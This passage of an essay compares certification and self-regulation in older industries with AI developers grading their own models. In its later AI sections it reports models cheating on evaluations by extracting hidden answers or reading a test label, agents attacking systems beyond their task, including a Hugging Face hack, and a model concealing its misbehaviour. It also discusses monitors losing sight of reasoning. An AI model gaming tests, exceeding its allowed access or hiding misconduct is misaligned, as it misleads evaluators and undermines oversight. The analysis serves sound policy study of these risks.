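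Chile's government controls how many car inspection stations may open in each area, so competition can increase suddenly, and researchers can compare results before and after. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin found that stations began misreporting as soon as they had a competitor. Giving each area to a single station lowered emissions and the share of cars that passed, without making the service worse.

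Companies can still compete for the right to run that station, so the government can keep price competition. Drivers keep paying for their own tests, which suggests that removing the customer's choice can help even if the customer still pays. But a monopoly station could demand bribes from drivers who have nowhere else to go, so it would also need occasional checks. Having only a few assessors is not enough if customers can still choose among them, as bond issuers could with the rating agencies.

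### How strong the evidence is for each feature

| Design feature | Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay, repeat readings and a later bonus, together | False reports fell by about 80% | Experiment |
| Twice as many inspections, with the extra ones chosen at random | Compliance rose only slightly | Experiment |
| Announcing more audits | No effect on compliance | Small experiment |
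| Letting officials choose which plants to inspect | Three times the reduction in pollution | Model based on an experiment |
| A bonus for accuracy | Reported pollution jumped when it began | Observation during an experiment |
| Preventing customers from choosing their inspector | Fewer cars passed and emissions fell | Observation |
| Random assignment or central pay alone | Unknown | Argument |

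All of these studies concern things that somebody can measure again. The Gujarat auditors' bonus depended on how well their readings matched second readings taken at the same chimneys a few days later. No such check exists for an auditor who estimates how often a reactor core will melt, or whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

Paying another analyst for a second estimate would be a poor substitute. The two analysts could disagree as widely as the teams that assessed the European ammonia store, and the regulator couldn't tell which was right. If an auditor's bonus depended on agreeing with the second analyst, the auditor's safest strategy would be to use the database and assumptions that most analysts use. The two would then agree more often without being any more accurate.

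A regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them centrally even for estimates of rare disasters, because neither step requires a repeat reading. However, there is no experimental evidence that these two steps work by themselves. The regulator could also use repeat readings and bonuses for the parts of an estimate that can be measured. For an offshore platform, these include how often gas leaks, how quickly the emergency valves close and how long the crew takes to reach the refuge. An auditor would then have a reason to get those inputs right, even if nobody could check the final probability.

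## The case for enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation

Nobody can re-measure the chance of a rare disaster the way Gujarat's engineering colleges re-measured smoke. Some legal scholars argue that the best a government can do is make each firm write controls for its own hazards, then oversee and enforce them. They reason that hazards differ from firm to firm, and that each firm knows its own best. They also argue that fixed rules lag behind technology and encourage firms to do the minimum, and that the state can't hire enough experts to keep up.

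The Robens committee made most of this argument in Britain in 1972, but it wanted few prosecutions. A decade later an Australian criminologist proposed similar freedom for firms with many more convictions. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, set out a scheme that works as follows:

1. Each company writes rules for its own hazards. A government agency approves them or sends them back as too weak, after citizens' groups have had a chance to comment. The rules must meet minimum standards that the legislature sets.
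2. The company creates a compliance group to enforce the rules, independent of the managers it inspects.
3. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency. A director who keeps quiet commits a crime.
4. Government inspectors audit the group, make occasional spot checks and prosecute companies that break their own rules.

Companies too small to afford a compliance group would still face ordinary government inspections.

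Parts of this scheme already existed. American coal mines wrote their own roof-support plans, and a federal agency approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for not following the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analysed laws that make firms study their hazards and plan controls without prescribing the equipment or the result. The Australian law professor Christine Parker developed the broader idea of meta-regulation in *The Open Corporation* (2002). She wanted companies to evaluate their own self-regulation and report the results, so that regulators could judge whether it was achieving the law's purpose. *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*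 (Coglianese and Nash) likewise describes a "meta-regulator" that directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to decide whether they do it adequately.

| Arrangement | Who writes the controls | What the state does | What it can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | The firm or its trade association | Little or nothing | Only breaches of general law |
| Enforced self-regulation | The firm | Approves the rules and audits the firm's compliance group | Breaches of the firm's own rules |
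| Management-based regulation | The firm, following planning steps set by law | Checks the planning and often the results of it; may or may not approve the plan | Failure to plan or, under some laws, to follow the plan |
| Meta-regulation | The firm, sometimes with outside bodies | Judges how well the firm regulates itself | Depends on the law; the term covers both of the previous rows |

### Do the premises hold?

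Hazards differ between firms. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote safety rules for fruit juice, it observed that no two processors had the same source of ingredients, technique or facilities. But different firms don't always need different rules. Officials told Braithwaite that about 90% of coal mines' dust-control plans were simply questionnaires from their agency that the companies had filled in.

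Coglianese and Lazer make a more limited case, that management-based rules make most sense when firms vary and the harm is hard to measure. If firms are similar, a standard technical rule is cheaper, and if regulators can easily measure the harm, they should limit it directly. By that reasoning, old gas pipelines were a poor candidate for management-based rules, since a standard pressure test would probably have exposed the bad weld at San Bruno.

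Braithwaite's interviews at drug companies support the claim that firms know their own plants best. At one Australian factory, three inspectors from the American headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect it. A quality manager at another company secretly added weak samples to the laboratory's work to see whether staff would report them, which government inspectors had no authority to do.

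However, a company can know its plant well without knowing how likely a rare disaster is. Few companies have seen one of their own reactors or refineries fail, so a regulator that collects honest reports from the whole industry can know more about the risk than any one company. Japan's regulator, for example, could have known more about slipping control rods if it had received such reports.

There is also some evidence that outside rules encourage minimal effort. An executive at an international drug company told Braithwaite that if the company fudged a research result, it was the health department's job to find out. Braithwaite expected companies to feel more responsible for rules they had written themselves. But managers can also use a regulator's approval of their plan to avoid responsibility for it, which is why the British offshore regulator "accepts" safety cases instead of approving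 them.

Company-written rules still require government experts, who are in short supply. Mine officials needed only about two working days to review most plans, but up to 30 for an innovative one. A flexible system is supposed to encourage innovative plans, so its main benefit also creates the most work for the regulator. An agency that doesn't review these plans thoroughly can miss an unusual danger. Airlines write their own procedures for each route, and aviation authorities approve them. Braithwaite thought that too little official scrutiny of an unusual route was partly responsible for the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight in Antarctica with 257 people aboard.

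### Judging the people who build aircraft

More money might not give regulators the expertise they lack. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) argues that the FAA could not judge new aircraft properly even with infinite resources, because it lacks the knowledge that comes from building them.

His main example is the test of whether a jet engine can survive hitting a bird. Engineers run the engine at high speed and fire a bird into it from a cannon at 200 knots. Critics wanted 250 knots, the speed limit for aircraft below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird could make the test easier, because each fan blade would cut off a lighter slice of it, but the pilots' association doubted this. The bird must also strike the engine's most vulnerable point, and engineers can disagree about where that is. No rulebook can settle all such questions, and certifying an aircraft involves a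 vast number of them.

Engineers answer technical questions about aircraft partly with tacit knowledge, skill that they acquire through practice and can't fully write down. The FAA therefore replaces technical questions that it can't answer with the social question of whose judgement to trust. It relied more on trusted insiders as aircraft became more complex. In 1980, about three company engineers acted on its behalf for each member of its own certification staff. By 1992 there were 11, and over 30 in some specialised fields.

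If Downer is right, hiring more government engineers will help less than reformers hope, and the FAA should instead put more effort into choosing the company engineers who act for it, checking their past judgements and protecting them from their managers. Under the system he studied, the FAA chose these engineers itself, although the manufacturers usually nominated them. Under the later system of company units, it gave up this kind of judgement, which on Downer's account it was best placed to make. Boeing selected the members of its unit until Congress, in 2020, required the FAA to approve each new one.

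His argument explains the bird test better than it explains the 737 MAX. Questioning the plane's reliance on a single sensor didn't require years of experience at Boeing. Trusting engineers also fails if they share a mistaken assumption, as Boeing's did about how quickly pilots would react.

In a later paper comparing aircraft with nuclear reactors, Downer argues that calculations of a new airframe's reliability can't work in principle but do work in practice, for reasons specific to aviation. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, which he calls "innovative restraint", and large fleets reveal faults that the calculations missed. The FAA can therefore compare engineers' past judgements with the record of millions of flights. A regulator of a new technology, or of one that rarely fails, has no such record and less reason to trust the people who build it.

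### The pyramid of sanctions

A regulator that trusts firms also needs a way to respond when one abuses that trust. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which includes an expanded version of the 1982 proposal, Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a pyramid of rising sanctions. The regulator begins with persuasion. If the firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning, a civil penalty, prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally revocation. It moves back down when the firm improves. Most cases should stay at the lower levels because firms know they could eventually lose their licences.

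The same approach can govern how much freedom an industry gets. A government can start with self-regulation, move to enforced self-regulation if firms abuse it, and then impose detailed rules.

The threat of closure is often hard to believe. A government can close one restaurant, but it will hesitate to close its only large aircraft maker or a bank that is already short of capital. Lesser penalties then have to be severe enough to deter firms, and often they aren't, as with the small fines that American offshore operators faced before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

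Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a regulator and a firm that negotiate constantly would grow too close. They proposed giving public-interest groups, such as unions and environmental organisations, the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to take legal action if the regulator doesn't. Coal miners had already shown that this could work, since their protests had forced the federal agency to withdraw its approval of some roof plans. The miners worked under those roofs and could see their faults. Outsiders would have struggled more with Chubu Electric's earthquake estimate, because even the regulator never received the waves the company had discarded.

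### Does making firms plan reduce harm?

The best evidence comes from American laws on toxic chemicals. Fourteen states required factories to study their use of these chemicals and plan how to reduce it. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used differences between states to compare factories that had to plan with those that did not. The laws appear to have reduced reported releases by roughly 30%, although the effect faded after about six years.

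Requiring firms to plan can help because a firm may not look for savings until a law makes it. Massachusetts required companies to write plans for reducing their chemical use but not to carry them out, and about 80% of the plants in one survey reported carrying out at least some of their projects. This result may not extend to rare disasters, because using less of a chemical often saves money, while building a stronger refuge on an oil platform usually doesn't.

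The factories also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A later estimate put the reduction from state pollution-prevention programmes, including voluntary ones, at 11–15%. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such methods can help but are unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection.

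Making firms carry out their plans can also discourage them from looking for hazards. Suppose, adapting an example from Coglianese and Lazer, that a firm sees a 10% chance that a $70,000 study will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will pay for it. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a safety measure costing $600,000, which the law would force the firm to adopt. The study's value falls to $40,000, less than it costs, so the firm won't do it voluntarily. If the law requires the study too, the firm has a reason to leave the expensive hazard out.

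Food safety illustrates both the promise and this danger. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to draw up plans that identified where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and record whether they kept to them. Salmonella contamination then fell by about 10–60%, depending on the product. But the department also introduced Salmonella limits and testing, so the plans alone don't explain the fall. When it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. Those plants may not have been typical, but contamination evidently could fall despite many poor plans, perhaps because the department was measuring it.

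In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when self-policing changes what firms do. They followed American industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, including some that had promised the government to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise if regulators inspected them heavily and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. Because facilities chose whether to make the promise, the study can't fully separate the promise's effect from differences between the firms that made it and those that didn't. Still, the results suggest that self-policing works best alongside inspections and is least suited to the firms regulators worry about most.

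### The critics and the expertise paradox

A common objection is that firms will comply only cosmetically, producing manuals and committees that change nothing. Lodge and Hood (2024), in *The Risk of Risk Regulation*, recall the accounting scholar Michael Power's warning that audits can become "rituals of verification". The railway whose train destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic had a safety management system on paper. Braithwaite answered that government auditors should examine what the compliance group does, including how many violators the company has disciplined. That is better than counting manuals, though a company could still improve its figures by punishing junior staff for trivial offences.

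Critics also point to the unequal power of the two sides. A company's lawyers will study its draft rules more closely than any official can, and they may slip in weak provisions. Braithwaite conceded that he had no satisfactory answer, but replied that companies also shape the rules that governments write. An American drug industry leader had boasted that every one of some 60 proposed regulations included a significant part of his association's suggestions. Government rules are therefore not free of industry influence, but letting companies write the first draft could still increase that influence.

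The most serious objection is that governments leave the analysis to firms because they lack experts, but they need nearly the same experts to tell whether the analysis is good. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at meat plants continuously. They could check whether staff followed the safety plan, but they could not judge whether the plan was sound. Officials at two of the department's largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing the safety plans for all their plants could take up to five more years.

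Defenders reply that checking an analysis takes less work than producing it. That is true for a routine mine plan, but much less so for an earthquake estimate, which a reviewer may have to recalculate to find an error. A better reply is that the regulator can use the firm's own experts, because under Braithwaite's proposal the firm's compliance director must tell the regulator about any objection that management overrules. The regulator then learns where to send its few specialists. At Chubu, where managers dismissed internal warnings, such a report might have alerted the Japanese regulator years before the whistleblower did.

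This works only if somebody inside the firm objects, so it would not reveal an honest mistake that everyone shares. Staff may also write less frankly if they expect the government to read their reports. The FDA accepted this argument in the late 1970s and agreed not to request the findings of drug laboratories' quality units in routine inspections. Braithwaite proposed a sensible compromise in which the reports stay confidential as long as managers act on them.

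### What both sides accept

Defenders and critics largely agree that these regimes need a credible threat of sanction. But even a large penalty deters senior managers only if somebody tells them about the violation in time. Allied Chemical earned about $600,000 a year from the pesticide Kepone, and polluting a river with it cost the company almost $30 million in fines, settlements and other expenses. Its chief executive had not known what Kepone was until the scandal.

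Staff who report problems therefore need protection, and regulators should avoid punishing firms for candour. After an employee found contamination in SmithKline's nasal sprays, the company recalled 1.2 million bottles and treated her as something of a hero. Its executives told Braithwaite they were discouraged when an FDA press release implied that the agency had found the problem and forced the recall.

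The regulator also needs enough experts of its own to recalculate a few important estimates and recognise when a firm has left something out. Finally, it needs outcomes it can check. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the case for management-based rules is strongest where harm is difficult to measure. The meat regulators partly solved this problem by testing for Salmonella, which is far easier to count than the illnesses each plant causes.

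## AI developers that assess their own models

Companies that build the most capable AI models estimate the models' dangers themselves, and they control more of the process than Boeing or Volkswagen did. A company decides which abilities would be dangerous enough to need extra protection. It chooses the tests, runs them, judges the results, publishes them in a document called a system card and decides whether to release the model. Boeing's unit members signed on behalf of an agency that could overrule them, but neither the United States nor the European Union requires an AI developer to get an agency's approval before releasing a model.

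### OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for several kinds of danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended ("hardened") critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. As with the severity classes for aircraft failures, a few words determine how much protection the company must provide, and "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement.

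OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company replaced three earlier cybersecurity tests, two of them because its models had become too good for the scores to mean much. The replacements were four public tests and two of OpenAI's own. In one public test, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected this was too high because Astra might have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

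OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without advice. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. It took at most 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI hasn't named either product because the flaws may still be unfixed. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't repeat the test.

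The security company Irregular also tested Astra. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest set of real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges. Both of OpenAI's conditions concern hardened systems, so the company could have used these results to argue for a lower rating, but it relied on its own more alarming results. OpenAI had let Astra run up to 64 helper agents in its own trials, which may explain the difference.

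In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its model Astra. On 1 September it confirmed the rating and announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, with the most advanced cybersecurity functions limited to a small group. An internal advisory group made the recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. Outside testers had attacked the safeguards, but only OpenAI judged whether they were sufficient.

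### Pass marks for biology

Astra's rating for biological weapons depended on pass marks that OpenAI had set only recently. OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" if it could help a novice with a known pathogen and "Critical" if it could help an expert with a new one. OpenAI can't test for the "Critical" level directly, so it uses four prediction problems from ordinary laboratory research instead. Three of the problems were new, and all four pass marks were preliminary.

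| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | OpenAI's pass mark for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI consulted outside experts about the pass marks, including 14 it surveyed about the marks for the three new tests. It says the marks are hard to set and expects to change both the marks and the methods. This is reasonable for new tests, but it also means a company could raise a pass mark as its models approach it. A regulator could prevent that by requiring the company to register each mark before testing and explain any later change.

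A test that OpenAI retired shows how easily such measurements go wrong. The model was given groups of five proteins and had to pick out those that would bind to a target, but it was not told that each group contained exactly one. Some unfinished versions of Astra inferred this from a label in the test's software containing the phrase "single_true". OpenAI found the mistake by reading the models' work, and outsiders who saw only the scores would have missed it.

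Readers of system cards often lack details about how developers tested their models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It found that developers could improve some of their reporting by copying one another, but that other aspects were relatively neglected across the industry.

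### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic has to judge whether its models could automate AI research, which might make AI advance faster than anyone could make it safe. By early 2026, its models were passing most of the tests it used for this. Its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met that threshold.

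METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's survey of 16 employees in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Five employees had at first given less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds, although one never directly answered the question. The most reassuring answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as one who saw none. Anthropic also told staff on the form that it would use the survey to decide whether the model needed a higher safety level, and described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see".

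Following up only the worrying answers biases a survey even if every correction is right. Suppose three employees misread the question and sound too worried, while three others misread it and sound too relaxed. If the company contacts only the first three, it corrects the errors that make the model look dangerous but not those that make it look safe. METR had seen only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

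METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It also objected that a model could dangerously accelerate research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

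Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its method couldn't support it. This weakness will matter more as models get close to the threshold. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic again judged the research risk to be low, because the model was much less capable than its human researchers and was speeding up their work no faster than the existing trend. METR's testing was consistent with this.

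It has become harder for Anthropic to judge how much its models could help people make chemical and biological weapons. The company uses two thresholds. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it rated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1, partly because it judged the model no more dangerous in this respect than Mythos 5. If it was wrong about Mythos 5, it could also be wrong about Opus 5. It held the same judgement about Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

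*Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on that model's system card, describes how Anthropic assesses a model before release. One team evaluates the model's abilities, a second criticises the first team's work, and a senior safety official receives the result. The chief executive then decides. An internal critic can catch a careless mistake, but all of these people work for the company that wants to sell the model.

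AI models also do some of the assessing. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether its simulations of Astra at work looked real. People couldn't read tens of thousands of transcripts, so companies need some automation. But a model may overlook the same things as the model it grades, and a company can measure how often that happens only by having people grade a random sample.

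### How one scoring choice moves a result

An outside tester can have the same freedom of choice as the company. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

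| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

How the tester counts cheating can change the model's horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. In a hypothetical test, a model attempts ten 12-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester drops those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The first method puts the horizon below 12 hours, and the other two put it above.

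Counting cheating as failure shows what the model did within the rules, but the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind a newer Anthropic model by METR's standard method. By the most generous method, Sol would have been far ahead of both.

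METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. A company could have reported only the figure that suited it without inventing anything, much as European carmakers chose their tyre pressures.

### What outside evaluators get

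Outsiders have now checked several of the developers' most important findings, with mixed results.

| The developer's finding | Its own evidence | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| Astra has Critical cybersecurity abilities | Attacks on a browser and an operating system, plus six automated tests | Irregular found a large improvement but no success against fully hardened targets |
| Astra falls short of Critical in biology | Four prediction tests | SecureBio, a research nonprofit, measured related skills and recorded its highest scores yet on some |
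| Astra respects limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated tasks and traps | The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra still sometimes attacked targets outside its task |
| Opus 4.6 cannot automate research | A survey of 16 staff | METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate |
| Fable 5.1 poses a low research risk | Anthropic's own assessment | METR's testing was consistent with this |

The British institute's result shows why a different tester is useful. OpenAI had set traps for its models after an incident in July 2026, when its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the trap in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The British institute built a different simulation, in which a hard cybersecurity task seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention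 the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. No real systems were at risk, and the rates may not carry over to them. But someone who read only OpenAI's trap test might have thought the problem was solved. OpenAI published both results, and six days after the release it added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability.

Outside evaluators usually work on the developer's terms.

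| Review | Time and access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a version with fewer restrictions and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| METR on Anthropic's risk report | About seven weeks, with some unpublished evidence | Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing |
| Apollo Research on Astra | Three days, two of them with fast access to the model and its reasoning | OpenAI summarised the results in its system card |
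| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | Six days at OpenAI's offices | OpenAI could redact information |

Apollo, which tests models for deception, thought that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in Astra were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain one of its free models for dangerous uses. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines determined which kinds were in scope. METR says that when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their internal models for a wider report, the companies approved which unpublished evidence could appear.

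These controls don't seem to have changed METR's conclusions much. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review of the GPT-5.6 Sol post was for confidential information, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its findings on the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on unpublished information. METR warned that the public shouldn't treat the Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

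METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Working unpaid removes the pressure that a fee puts on auditors and rating agencies. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company to invite it back, and could lose access by being too critical.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators permanently, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These "embedded" evaluators could observe a model during training instead of getting access for a few days at the end. Their independence would depend on who chooses and pays them and whether they can publish without permission. The members of Boeing's unit were also embedded, and their managers could affect their pay. METR also wants investigators of serious incidents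 to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Are developers hiding the risks?

OpenAI does not appear to have simply under-reported its risks in 2026. It gave Astra its highest danger rating although an outside tester's results could have supported a lower one, and it warned the public weeks before it was sure. It paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back some larger training runs for longer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, disclosed that the company's monitors had become less able to detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. Later in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra,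 which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests.

There are less flattering explanations for some of these disclosures. Customers learn from a "Critical" rating that the model is extremely capable, and the rating didn't stop OpenAI from releasing Astra two days later. A bank that reports more risk must hold more capital, but an AI developer that reports more risk mainly has to convince itself that its safeguards are adequate. The public also can't compare the findings a company discloses with those it withholds. But shelving a finished model costs money and gives rivals time, so the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is harder to dismiss as marketing.

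Research found that banks understated risk most when they were short of capital, which suggests a better test for AI developers. The equivalent pressure on a developer would be falling behind a rival or running out of money. If its ratings became more lenient then, that would be strong evidence of under-reporting. Nobody has enough ratings yet to make this comparison, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both near the front of the field in 2026.

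Honest optimism seems a greater danger than lying in the cases that outsiders have examined. The wording, answers and follow-up of Anthropic's staff survey all favoured a reassuring result, which could happen without anyone intending it. METR is also somewhat reassured by the companies' candour. OpenAI had told it about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved and tried to conceal it, and METR reasoned that a company able to catch and report these would probably notice something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection.

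### The case for self-assessment

Developers have good reasons to do most of the testing themselves. They have the model months before anyone else, so only they can find a danger during training, when a model can already do harm. The Hugging Face attack happened before any release. Developers can also test versions that don't refuse dangerous requests, which would be unwise to share widely. Publishing the details of a biological test or an unpatched flaw could help an attacker. METR considers it very reasonable for a developer to check an outside report for trade secrets.

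A government that tried to do this work would also need staff who could match the developers' expertise. OpenAI's tests of Astra included debugging the company's unpublished research experiments and writing code for the company's own hardware. Few outsiders could have designed these tests. Legal scholars make this argument for letting firms write their own controls, and it fits AI unusually well because the hazards are new and there are few firms.

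However, these reasons support letting the developer run the tests more than letting it set the pass mark, judge the result and decide on release. A carmaker can test emissions in its own laboratory against a limit that parliament has set, but no law limits how capable a model may be at breaking into computers.

### Who writes and who checks under the law

The new AI laws mostly leave the developer's estimate in place and differ in who may question it.

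| Law or agreement | Who writes the estimate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, through an internal assessment in most cases | National authorities, after the system is on the market; an outside body first in some cases |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The developer | The European Commission, which can demand information, evaluate the model and impose fines |
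| California's SB 53 | The developer | The state can penalise false statements; the law requires no audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | The state, with duties similar to California's |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | An auditor |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The company | An external auditor, but nobody can enforce the accord |

Most providers of AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, can certify their own compliance, as Hyundai and Kia did in the United States. In 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models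 must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test a model, a check similar to the recalculation that Japan's nuclear regulator declined to do.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. They must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no agency has to approve the framework first. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to face the strictest duties.

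Two other California bills, introduced in 2025, proposed rules for AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state license private organisations to certify developers, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. This protection would give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct. Illinois's audits could have the same problem as pollution audits in Gujarat if developers choose and pay their auditors.

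President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

### A proposal for auditing

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out what a stricter system might look like. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They would grade each audit by how much confidence it deserves, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels":

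- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The proposal recommends it as a starting point for all developers of highly capable models.
- Level 2 gives auditors more unpublished information and has them take less on trust. The proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- Levels 3 and 4 would require much deeper verification, and nobody can yet carry them out. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

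The scale would stop a company from presenting three days of testing as a full audit. It also shows how far the industry is from being able to detect determined deception. Even a level 2 audit might not reveal that a company had discarded unfavourable results, as Chubu Electric did with its earthquake simulations.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they want a body to supervise the auditors. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies, but don't commit to one. Several of them work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would gain from more auditing. Still, the proposal is stricter than those organisations' current practice.

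### Where the older industries are a guide

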